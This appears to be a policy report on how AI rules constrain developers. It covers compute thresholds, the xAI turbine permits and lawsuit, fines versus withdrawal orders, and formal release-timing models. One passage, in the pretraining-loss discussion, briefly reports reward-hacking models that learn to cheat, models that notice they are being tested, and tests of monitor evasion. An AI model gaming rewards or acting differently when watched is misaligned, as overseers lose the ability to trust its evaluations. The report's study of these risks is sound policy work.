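### How to count operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate the total.

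In the hardware method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' top speed and the average share of that speed they reached. Nvidia's H100, which AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, can do about 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed would need 29 days to reach 10^25 operations. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take 100,000 chips.

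The architecture method estimates training compute from the model's size and the amount of training text. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a fragment of a word) of that text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American ones.

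Developers also have to decide which computation to count. In the EU, they count everything that contributes directly to the finished parameters, including generating artificial training data and later fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. California likewise counts the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Neither counts the computation a model uses to answer users.

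### Why legislators chose this measure

Lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable models, but dangerous capabilities are hard to list and harder to check for. The Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy" but defend it because it is a single number that reflects both the model's size and the amount of data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, lists three advantages: there are established methods for measuring compute, outsiders who run or monitor data centres may be able to verify it, and developers can estimate it before the model exists.

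The last advantage is the hardest to replace, because nobody can test a model before it is trained. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for the ability to pause AI development worldwide, adds that capability tests miss dangers nobody thought to test for.

| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
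| Other condition | None | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| Can a developer contest it? | Yes, by showing that the model lacks top-level capabilities | No such procedure |
| Can officials include a model below it? | Yes | No such procedure |

The EU's version leaves more room for judgement. A developer must notify the Commission of a very large training run, and can argue in the notice that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end if the Commission accepts the argument, but if it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the systemic-risk tier on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

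The Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology makes that necessary. It would do so by delegated act, which could also add benchmarks to the criteria, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains. The Parliament and the member states' governments would then have three months to object, and could extend that by another three. Even three months is longer than the nine weeks between OpenAI's leading models in 2026. The Commission can change a figure in guidelines faster. It uses a lower threshold of 10^23 to identify general-purpose models, and it changed that number between a consultation in the spring of 2025 and the final text in July.

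In California, only the legislature can change the compute threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the failed SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Those companies are probably the outsiders best placed to check a developer's count of the compute it used.

### Frontier models below the threshold

Compute thresholds have quickly become outdated. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, which makes it less likely that outsiders can verify the figure without access to the data centre.

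In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong quotes Anthropic as saying that many of its models used "considerably less" than the 10^26 threshold, and reports a clarification on social media that the count includes reinforcement learning. Another user pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. But the law requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a frontier model, which it defines by the 10^26 threshold. If California counts compute the way Anthropic does, most of the Claude models released in the law's first year needed no report.

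Two things soften that conclusion. The public may have lost little so far, because Anthropic publishes safety documents with its leading models anyway. The legal count could also be higher than the company's, since SB 53 includes the computation used for an earlier model that the developer later modified. The EU's threshold is a tenth of SB 53's and probably still covers most of these models.

Better methods will keep moving models of a given capability below a fixed compute threshold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same benchmark performance a year later with a sixth of the computation. A 2024 estimate by Ho and others was slower, with the required computation halving about every eight months. The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 operations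 today.

| Time from now | At sixfold a year | If the requirement halves every eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Falls below the EU's 10^25 after | about 15 months | about 27 months |

At the faster rate, the performance that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would now take about 1.2 × 10^25. Both rates are averages over benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

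Whether this is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. If lawmakers worry about a fixed danger, such as a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall every year as models with that ability take less compute to train, which would bring more and smaller companies under the law. If they only want to watch the most capable models, the threshold has to follow the amount of compute the leading companies use, which may rise. A single fixed number won't serve either purpose for long, and legislators have mostly not said which one they have in mind.

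### Computation spent on running the model

Developers also get better results from a model by letting it work longer on each question, which uses more "test-time compute." *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and test-time compute as growing in importance relative to pretraining, traditionally the largest stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

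Beyond Training also lists four ways, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a model with frontier abilities while staying below a threshold:

- fine-tune a smaller model that has already been trained
- reuse parts of existing models
- expand an existing model
- spend unusually heavily on running the model

The law partly closes the first three routes, since California counts the computation used for an earlier model toward its threshold. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A firm could therefore improve a downloaded model substantially without taking on the developer's duties. The fourth route is harder to close in advance, because the customer often decides how long the model works.

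### A first filter and its possible replacements

Defenders of thresholds usually concede most of this. The California report concluded that training compute should not be the only test and may work best as an easy first filter for deciding which developers deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* reaches much the same conclusion. The EU's rules roughly fit that description, because officials can exempt a model that passes the threshold and include one that doesn't. The California and New York laws add a revenue test but no second look at the model itself, so an outdated threshold does more damage there.

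*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes counting a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The threshold would rise automatically as models improve, and it would cover a system that performs well because it runs for longer. But a developer could apply the definition only to a finished model, so it can't support a duty to notify officials before training. Someone would also have to choose the benchmarks, and companies would have a reason to do badly on them.

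In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Companies would adopt common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Gains in efficiency would not make this measure obsolete, as they do a count of operations, because it tracks how well the model predicts however the developer achieved it. The blogger Zvi welcomed the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but objected that it misses at least half the picture. By this measure GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Companies also split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

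Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply and raised similar doubts. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

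A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the number, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's recent models score better on its automated misalignment tests as their pretraining grows, though he cautioned that larger models are also better at noticing that they are being tested. He would combine measures including capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. The o3 comparison is hard to rebut, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in avoiding a limit on a single number because it sells models that gained a lot from reinforcement learning.

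All of these measures determine when someone should examine a model. A panel that Newsom convened went further in November 2026 and recommended letting California limit the use of AI to design AI. Developers would also have to disclose how much computation they use to automate their own research, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin describes the limit in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* as a cap on the computing power a company can devote to AI that does AI research. Unlike the present thresholds, this would restrict how much computing power a company could use. It is only a recommendation, and the legislature returns on 7 December.

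Someone would need to verify a cap. backslashN worried that if frontier models need so little computation, proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres may fail, because trailing developers could soon do dangerous training on unmonitored clusters.

### Waiting for electricity

Power is often the scarcer resource for a large developer. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that a data centre can be running in two to three years, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Dominion Energy, the utility serving northern Virginia's data centre cluster, expected some large new customers to wait up to seven years for a connection. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about 40 leading models in seven years.

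Generating more electricity takes time too. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation. The delay is partly engineering and partly procedure. For every project in the queue, including those that never get built, a utility has to study whether its lines and plants can carry the new load and decide who pays for upgrades.

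A company can avoid the queue by generating its own power, usually by burning gas. It then needs an air permit and may still have to wait for equipment. An Oak Ridge National Laboratory report put the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. Smaller turbines that arrive on trailers are easier to get, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied on them to power its data centres in the Memphis area.

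### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data centre. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said the turbines had no permits. xAI later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The county health department granted those permits in July 2025, about a year after the data centre started up.

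xAI then did much the same on a larger scale for Colossus 2. It put the power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line from the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. That July the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality wrote that it understood the turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on its trailer, and told the company it needed no air permit.

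| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August–December 2025 | xAI installs the first turbines, according to the NAACP's complaint |
| 10 March 2026 | Mississippi approves a permit for 41 permanent turbines |
| 14 April 2026 | The NAACP sues, counting at least 27 unpermitted turbines |
| June 2026 | The US Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the suit |
| July 2026 | The site has 59 turbines |
| August 2026 | The company says it will replace the unpermitted turbines with a permitted plant |
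| 19 October 2026 | Judge Debra Brown refuses the Justice Department's request |
| 30 October 2026 | Brown refuses xAI's own request to dismiss |

HNGN's *Elon Musk's AI Company xAI to Build Power Plant in Southaven* (2026) reported that hundreds of residents attended the public hearings before the March permit, and all of them opposed the project. The state's spokesperson said the draft permit met every legal and technical requirement. By then, turbines had been running at the site for months.

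The federal Clean Air Act generally requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large source of pollution, so that regulators can limit its emissions. The Act also lets private citizens sue over suspected violations. When the NAACP brought such a suit against xAI, the Justice Department argued that it could end the case because enforcement belongs to the federal government, and it called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". Judge Brown denied the request to dismiss the suit, saying that Congress had meant people to be able to sue even where governments choose not to enforce the Act, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

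Eleven days later she rejected xAI's main defence, holding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air quality plan, regardless of what the state regulator had told the company. According to Engadget's *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*, she reasoned that the power plant itself was not mobile. She has not made a final finding that xAI broke the law and has yet to rule on the NAACP's request for an order stopping the turbines while the case goes on.

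By October there were 69 turbines, two and a half times as many as when the NAACP sued. The NAACP's estimate of the possible pollution rose from about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year in the complaint to more than 5,000. Both figures describe what the turbines could emit, which may be more than they do emit. The state let some of them run for five months beyond the usual 12-month limit because the permanent turbines were late.

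The law had some effect on xAI. The company took 20 turbines out of Memphis, applied for permits at both sites, and promised in August to replace the unpermitted machines in Southaven. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that the replacement could take at least a year. But xAI got its power before its permits, and residents breathed the exhaust in the meantime. There is no sign that the law delayed the company's computing. Musk expected Colossus 2 to have about 1.2 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by the end of 2026.

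A preliminary order against the turbines could switch off part of a working data centre within days. Before granting one, a judge has to weigh the public interest, and the government's argument that the Pentagon relies on xAI may count for more at that stage than it did on the motion to dismiss.

### State and local limits

Other governments have put conditions on new data centres, and a few have refused them. A 2025 law lets Texas require new users of at least 75 megawatts to cut their demand in a grid emergency. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin in the early 2020s. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced that policy with a rule requiring new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match the power they request.

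Some local governments have refused more directly. St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year in August 2025. Tucson's city council voted that month against annexing land for a large project, but the developer continued the project outside the city. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. That total includes projects that were only delayed, and a developer that loses one site often finds another.

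Pressure over data centres reached state and federal government in 2026. In June Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium on AI data centres, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Pallone is in line to lead the committee now that Democrats have won the House, but President Trump could veto a moratorium bill. California's new laws of September 2026 include protections for people who live near data centres.

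### How each limit gives way

California set its threshold at 10^26 operations, which lawmakers took to mark an exceptionally large model. That much computation takes roughly 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity on H100 chips, assuming the 40% speed used earlier and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. The 27 turbines in the NAACP's complaint could generate at least 495 megawatts, enough to supply that electricity in about eight days. The state where the turbines are located said they needed no permit because they were temporary.

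Developers can get under a compute threshold at no extra cost by using better methods. These methods also reduce the electricity needed for a given capability, but power remains a limit because a rival with the same methods and more electricity can train a better model. Running models for customers, which compute thresholds don't count, also takes power. A company short of electricity therefore has to choose between training its next model and serving the current one.

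Companies can weaken the effect of power limits by spending money or building elsewhere. xAI built its plant in one state to serve a data centre in another, and the Tucson developer only had to leave the city. Irish developers can get a grid connection by paying for their own generation. These options favour rich companies over small ones, and they move the pollution and the strain on the grid to wherever people object least. Trailer-mounted turbines can arrive within months, but a company that wants a permitted plant or a new transmission line still has to plan years ahead, for models it can't yet describe.

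## When a slow rule binds: the cases compared

Most ways around a slow rule are clearly legal, though a court may still find that xAI's trailer-mounted turbines broke the law. The table lists these workarounds for the nine cases, with the age of each legal power and the time it took to affect a developer.

| Case | Law in force since | Time from trigger to effect | What changed | Lawful ways around |
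|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | 2018 | ChatGPT returned to Italy, with changes, 29 days after the order | Date, place, users' rights, training data | Launch elsewhere first, or move the European base to Dublin |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | 2025, enforceable from 2026 | First formal requests after three weeks, no visible product change yet | Who sees safety documents | Keep the model in testing, or argue that it resembles the last one |
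| EU technical standards | 2024 (AI Act) | 41 months from request to first standard | Start date of the high-risk rules | Sell the system before December 2027 |
| China's filing | 2022 and 2023 | Two to five months for a first model | Date of first launch, training data, answers | Update under an old filing, publish the weights, launch abroad |
| California and New York | 2026 and 2027 | No known enforcement | Published documents | Rewrite the safety framework and justify the change |
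| US export controls | 2018 | Hours | Date, users, filters | No quick one for a closed model |
| Chatbot lawsuits | Decades | About five weeks to parental controls, no verdict after 15 months | Features, minors' access | Settle before a verdict |
| Copyright lawsuits | Decades | Over four years from first download to first payment | Source of training data | Buy and scan books, or license them |
| Compute thresholds and power permits | 2024 and 1970 | Thresholds: no delay seen. Permits: about a year until xAI promised to replace its turbines | Paperwork, power equipment | Train with fewer operations, or build elsewhere |

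A law's age alone explains little about how quickly it constrains AI companies. The Commerce Department used a 2018 statute to take two models off the market in hours, while copyright law, which is far older, took more than four years to produce a payment from Anthropic. Fines don't seem to be the main constraint either. OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of Italy's order, more than a year and a half before the Garante fined it, and a court later annulled the fine.

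### When a fine is enough

Suppose a developer has a finished model and needs d more days to comply with a rule. Launching now would earn it V dollars of extra profit on each of those days. If it launches anyway, there is a chance p that it will have to pay a penalty F, but only T years later. Money due later costs less today, so the developer discounts it at a yearly rate r. A developer that cares only about profit will wait only if

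pF / (1 + r)^T > Vd

In an invented example, V is $10 million a day, d is 30 days, p is 10%, F is $1.5 billion, T is three years and r is 12%. The expected penalty is $150 million, which is worth about $107 million today. Launching early earns $300 million, so the developer launches early, even though the full penalty, F, is as large as the Anthropic book settlement.

That decision would reverse if the chance of paying rose to 28% or the penalty rose to $4.2 billion. The original fine would also be enough if d were smaller, for example if the developer needed only ten days to comply. This helps explain why developers generally meet paperwork duties such as the AI Act's model report, which they can write while they finish the model.

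V varies widely between models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal article, says OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September but stalled over the next two months, largely because GPT-6.2 had a lacklustre debut. In the example, the fine deters any launch worth less than about $3.6 million a day, so a penalty that would hold back a mediocre model may not deter the launch of a very good one.

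The chance of paying is the weakest number in the formula, because a regulator has to find the breach, impose the fine and then defend it in court. A Luxembourg court annulled the €746 million data protection fine that the country's regulator had imposed on Amazon in 2021, days before the Rome court annulled OpenAI's €15 million fine in March 2026. The Luxembourg court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, according to Cross-Border Data Forum, but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

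Economists often set this difficulty aside. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, finds that fines and audits raise safety spending in a model that assumes perfect enforcement. With p at 100%, the invented fine would be worth more than $1 billion today and would easily deter the launch. But the paper also gives a reason to think the formula exaggerates the temptation. Businesses that build on a model bear some of the cost when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one, and a developer can profit from taking care even without a fine.

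Real maximum penalties are easier to judge when compared with revenue. The Hindustan Times article puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November.

| Law | Maximum penalty at $50 billion a year | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (4%) | $2 billion | About 15 days |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (3%) | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | About half an hour |
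| California's SB 53 | $1 million | About ten minutes |

The table slightly overstates the EU caps because it uses OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a year. The EU calculates its caps from the previous financial year's turnover, which is lower for a growing company. California's $1 million penalty would be too small even if it were certain and immediate, because a delay costing $10 million a day would cost more than that in two and a half hours.

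The result changes if officials can take the model off the market. Let q be the chance that they do so soon after launch, and w the number of days the model stays off. The developer now expects to lose a further qVw, so it waits if

pF / (1 + r)^T + qVw > Vd

| Length of withdrawal | Chance of withdrawal needed to deter, with the same fine |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 64% |
| 60 days | 32% |
| 90 days | 21% |

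If a withdrawal is certain and lasts until the developer complies, launching early gains nothing, because the developer loses the same 30 days of profit a little later. Even a small fine then makes launching early worse than waiting. The formula probably understates the cost, because a company that switches off a product also loses customers who depended on it. But an order from one country removes only the profit earned there.

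### A speed limit and a release race

A rule that slows releases affects the developer's profit, but it can also help or harm everyone else. Two formal models from 2026 reach different conclusions about slowing down.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a technology whose wider use will either help or harm society, when nobody yet knows which. The firm can't reverse an increase in scale. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks. If society's payoff is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is increasing and convex. Such a firm gains disproportionately from success or doesn't bear all the harm from failure.

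Waiting has value even if the technology looks promising on today's evidence, because a firm that has already scaled up can't undo it if bad news arrives next year. Koh and Sanguanmoo call their solution an adaptive speed limit, a cap that changes as evidence comes in. In each period the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows, and sets the cap at that level. The firm pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap and faces an unlimited penalty if it goes over.

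They prove that no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however keen it is to gamble. The worst case is at least as bad as the case where the firm knows nothing extra, and in that case the regulator's own choice is the best available. If the firm knows more and chooses to go slower than the cap, society gains too, because any caution that benefits a reckless firm benefits everyone else even more. They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

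None of the nine cases has a rule like this. Compute thresholds stay fixed until someone amends them, and the EU abandoned its first date for the high-risk rules a week before that date. The unlimited penalty resembles a withdrawal order more than a fine. The assumption that scale can't be reversed fits downloadable weights well but hosted models less well, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5 overnight. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature.

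Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, looks at competition instead. Two firms develop similar models, which improve over time at a slowing rate, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market. A better model does less harm, but the firms ignore that harm when they choose a release date. Each wants to release just before the other, so both release far too early. In Qi's illustrative example, the first firm takes 70% of the market and time has no real-world unit. A negative social benefit score means that the harm exceeds the value to users.

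| Policy | Release time | Social benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of half the usual development time | 0.38 | −1.144 |
| No rule | 0.38 | −0.587 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.109 |
| Commitments that firms can't break unnoticed or unpunished | 2.40 | 0.702 |
| Minimum quality standard | 2.64 | 0.705 |

The surprising result is in the first row. Qi assumes that a firm must freeze its model when it announces it and then wait a fixed period before release. Firms respond by announcing earlier, so they release on the same date as before but with a less developed model. Qi says a delay would raise the model's quality if firms could keep improving it during the wait.

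The result doesn't follow from Qi's equations, however. A waiting period that applies equally to both firms shrinks the payoffs from going first and going second by the same factor. The two payoffs are still equal at the same moment, so the firms should still freeze their models at 0.38 and release them later. Qi's appendix derives this equality but moves the freeze earlier anyway. With this error corrected, a waiting period postpones a release without making the model worse.

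A delay could still lower quality if it applied to only some competitors. A company with a 30-day review would have to freeze its model 30 days sooner to launch on the same day as a foreign rival with no review. Qi's real-world example, China's filing requirement, doesn't fit the assumption of a frozen model well, because companies retrain their models between rounds of official testing.

Qi also assumes that a better model is a safer one. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but backwards for hacking skill, because extra months of development could make that danger worse. Hacking skill was the reason Commerce acted against Fable 5. The case for a minimum standard holds if officials can define the standard, and the EU's experience with JTC 21 shows how hard that is. Qi concedes that a standard nobody can define precisely may act as a delay.

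### Who can keep a model off the market

The formula suggests that officials who can block a product will bring about more change than officials who can only fine its maker. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a useful check on whether a power to stop a product is more than a claim, which is that someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. Among the nine cases, the Garante, China's internet regulator and the Commerce Department have stopped a general-purpose chatbot or held one back, and each obtained changes to a product within months or sooner.

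Rosenbacke and colleagues go too far when they write that, for most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything. This is true of evaluators such as METR, but the Commerce Department had shut down two of Anthropic's models four months before their paper appeared.

The Bard case supports the same explanation. Ireland's DPC never issued an order, but Google knew that it could and changed the product before launch. The best evidence comes from Italy, where OpenAI carried out the measures needed to get ChatGPT back online but, by the Garante's account, skipped the one on the same list that was due afterwards. The company, the regulator and the document were the same, so the most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's access to the Italian market was no longer at stake.

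Banning a company from a market does not force it to change if it can do without that market. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026 because the company would not engage with European data protection law. The ban kept the service away from Italians but did not improve it for anyone.

A regulator may also be unwilling to use a power it has. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office could have acted against Bard under nearly the same law as the DPC, but British users kept their access. The European Commission has been able to restrict models since August but has so far only sent questions. If nobody expects officials to use a power, q in the formula is close to zero.

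### Powers that officials already hold

Commerce could act in hours because Congress had already given it the authority. The University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* describes research by Alison Harcourt, Claudio Radaelli and Philipp Trein, who argue that the United States has "regulatory leashes" that officials pull when needed. They consider these more binding and easier to enforce than the EU's attempt to anticipate every risk in one comprehensive law.

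Their contrast works better between kinds of power than between continents, because existing law is fast only when the person who applies it doesn't have to persuade someone else first. The Garante acted quickly under existing law in 2023, when the United States had no comparable power over chatbots in use. Some American powers also constrain companies very loosely. The Federal Trade Commission's decades-old power over deceptive business practices has so far publicly led only to demands for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. California's attorney general sued OpenAI under an old consumer law within four months of the Hugging Face disclosure, but needs a judge to order any change, as do copyright owners and bereaved families.

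The drawback of that speed is that other developers can't comply in advance with a standard they have never seen. Mayer Brown suggested a partial remedy in June. Commerce could list its technical limits in 0Y521, a holding category in the export rules for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know what concerns the government. Writing a published limit would take longer than writing a letter to one company, but developers could then change their models before release instead of after.

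### Promises that someone can enforce

In Qi's example, commitments do almost as well as the ideal standard if rivals can see and punish a breach, and have no effect otherwise. The record since 2023 looks similar.

Suno retired its old music models because it had promised to in a settlement with Warner Music, which could have gone back to court if it hadn't. Anthropic's June commitments to the Commerce Department were backed by a threat to restore the export restrictions. Its 2023 promise to pause had no such backing, and the company dropped it when competition became intense. California's law lets a developer rewrite its framework before departing from it. Amodei's proposal for legally required pauses would close that loophole.

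The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less force. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI. The paper's model of competing laboratories predicts that the accord won't slow them, because each can still decide how much of its effort goes into research. The signatories have since agreed to dates for hiring auditors. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet those dates, but a company that missed one would face only embarrassment.

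These cases suggest that an enforceable promise needs a second party who benefits from it and can act alone. Warner Music met both conditions. A state attorney general is in a much weaker position to enforce a promise that the company both wrote and interprets.

### Rules that companies expect

Expectation is the hardest explanation to test, because when a company acts early there is no official decision to compare its action with. The United States comes close to providing a before-and-after comparison. Almost two years of government testing had little visible effect on OpenAI's launches, but the company limited GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce shut down Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation.

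OpenAI was answering a government request, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. The request and the threat came together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A request alone would probably have had less influence in May.

Expectations about distant rules seem weaker, especially when lawmakers have already postponed them once, as they did with the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Companies can also loosen their own commitments when the regulation they expected doesn't arrive. Anthropic gave the lack of effective regulation as one reason for dropping its promise to pause, which suggests that it had once expected the law to bind its rivals too.

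When Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors, it faced a new state law, a Senate bill and Garcia's lawsuit, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects on the decision. In the clearest examples of anticipation, though, someone had recently used a power, or filed a lawsuit, against a similar company. Anthropic, for example, began buying books after authors had sued OpenAI and Meta.

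### The releases nobody hears about

Much of the public argument about European regulation rests on lists of late products. Euronews (2025) published one that includes Sora, Apple Intelligence and Meta's social network Threads, which reached the EU five months after the United States. Such a list can't show how often regulation delays products, because it leaves out those that arrived on time. In GovAI's dataset, which includes on-time releases, roughly 334 of 375 model releases reached the EU with no delay relative to the United States.

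Regulation may not have caused all the late launches. Many European policymakers suspect that companies slow their launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy. If they are right, even a real delay that a company blames on regulation is longer than the rule required.

The opposite error is harder to correct because a count of delays misses every change that a developer made in time for launch. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* says that its discussions with companies led several of them to add safeguards before launching in the EU, but the passage doesn't name the companies. A regulator has an interest in claiming such successes, but the claim is plausible because Google and Meta both publicly made changes of this kind.

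A product can also launch with features missing, whether on time or late. Meta's assistant, for example, reached 41 European countries late and in a text-only version, according to ITdaily's *Meta AI finally comes to Europe, but with limited functions*. A dataset of release dates records the delay but not the missing features.

Comparing famous cases has the same weakness. Orders, lawsuits and leaked letters leave dated documents, but a lawyer's private advice not to use a dataset usually doesn't. The nine cases therefore probably make control of market access and existing official powers look somewhat too important compared with expectation. They may also exaggerate how often rules bind, because a rule that everyone ignores gets little coverage.

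*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face for explicit references to the AI Act, covering more than 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and apps, one million discussions and 73 million recorded changes. Model developers who cited the Act mostly did so to document their own work, while app developers who cited it mostly built tools and resources around it. The method misses developers who comply without naming the law and counts those who name it without changing anything.

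Internal records are much better evidence, but companies rarely publish them. Anthropic's reasons for switching from pirated books to paper ones became public because three authors sued.
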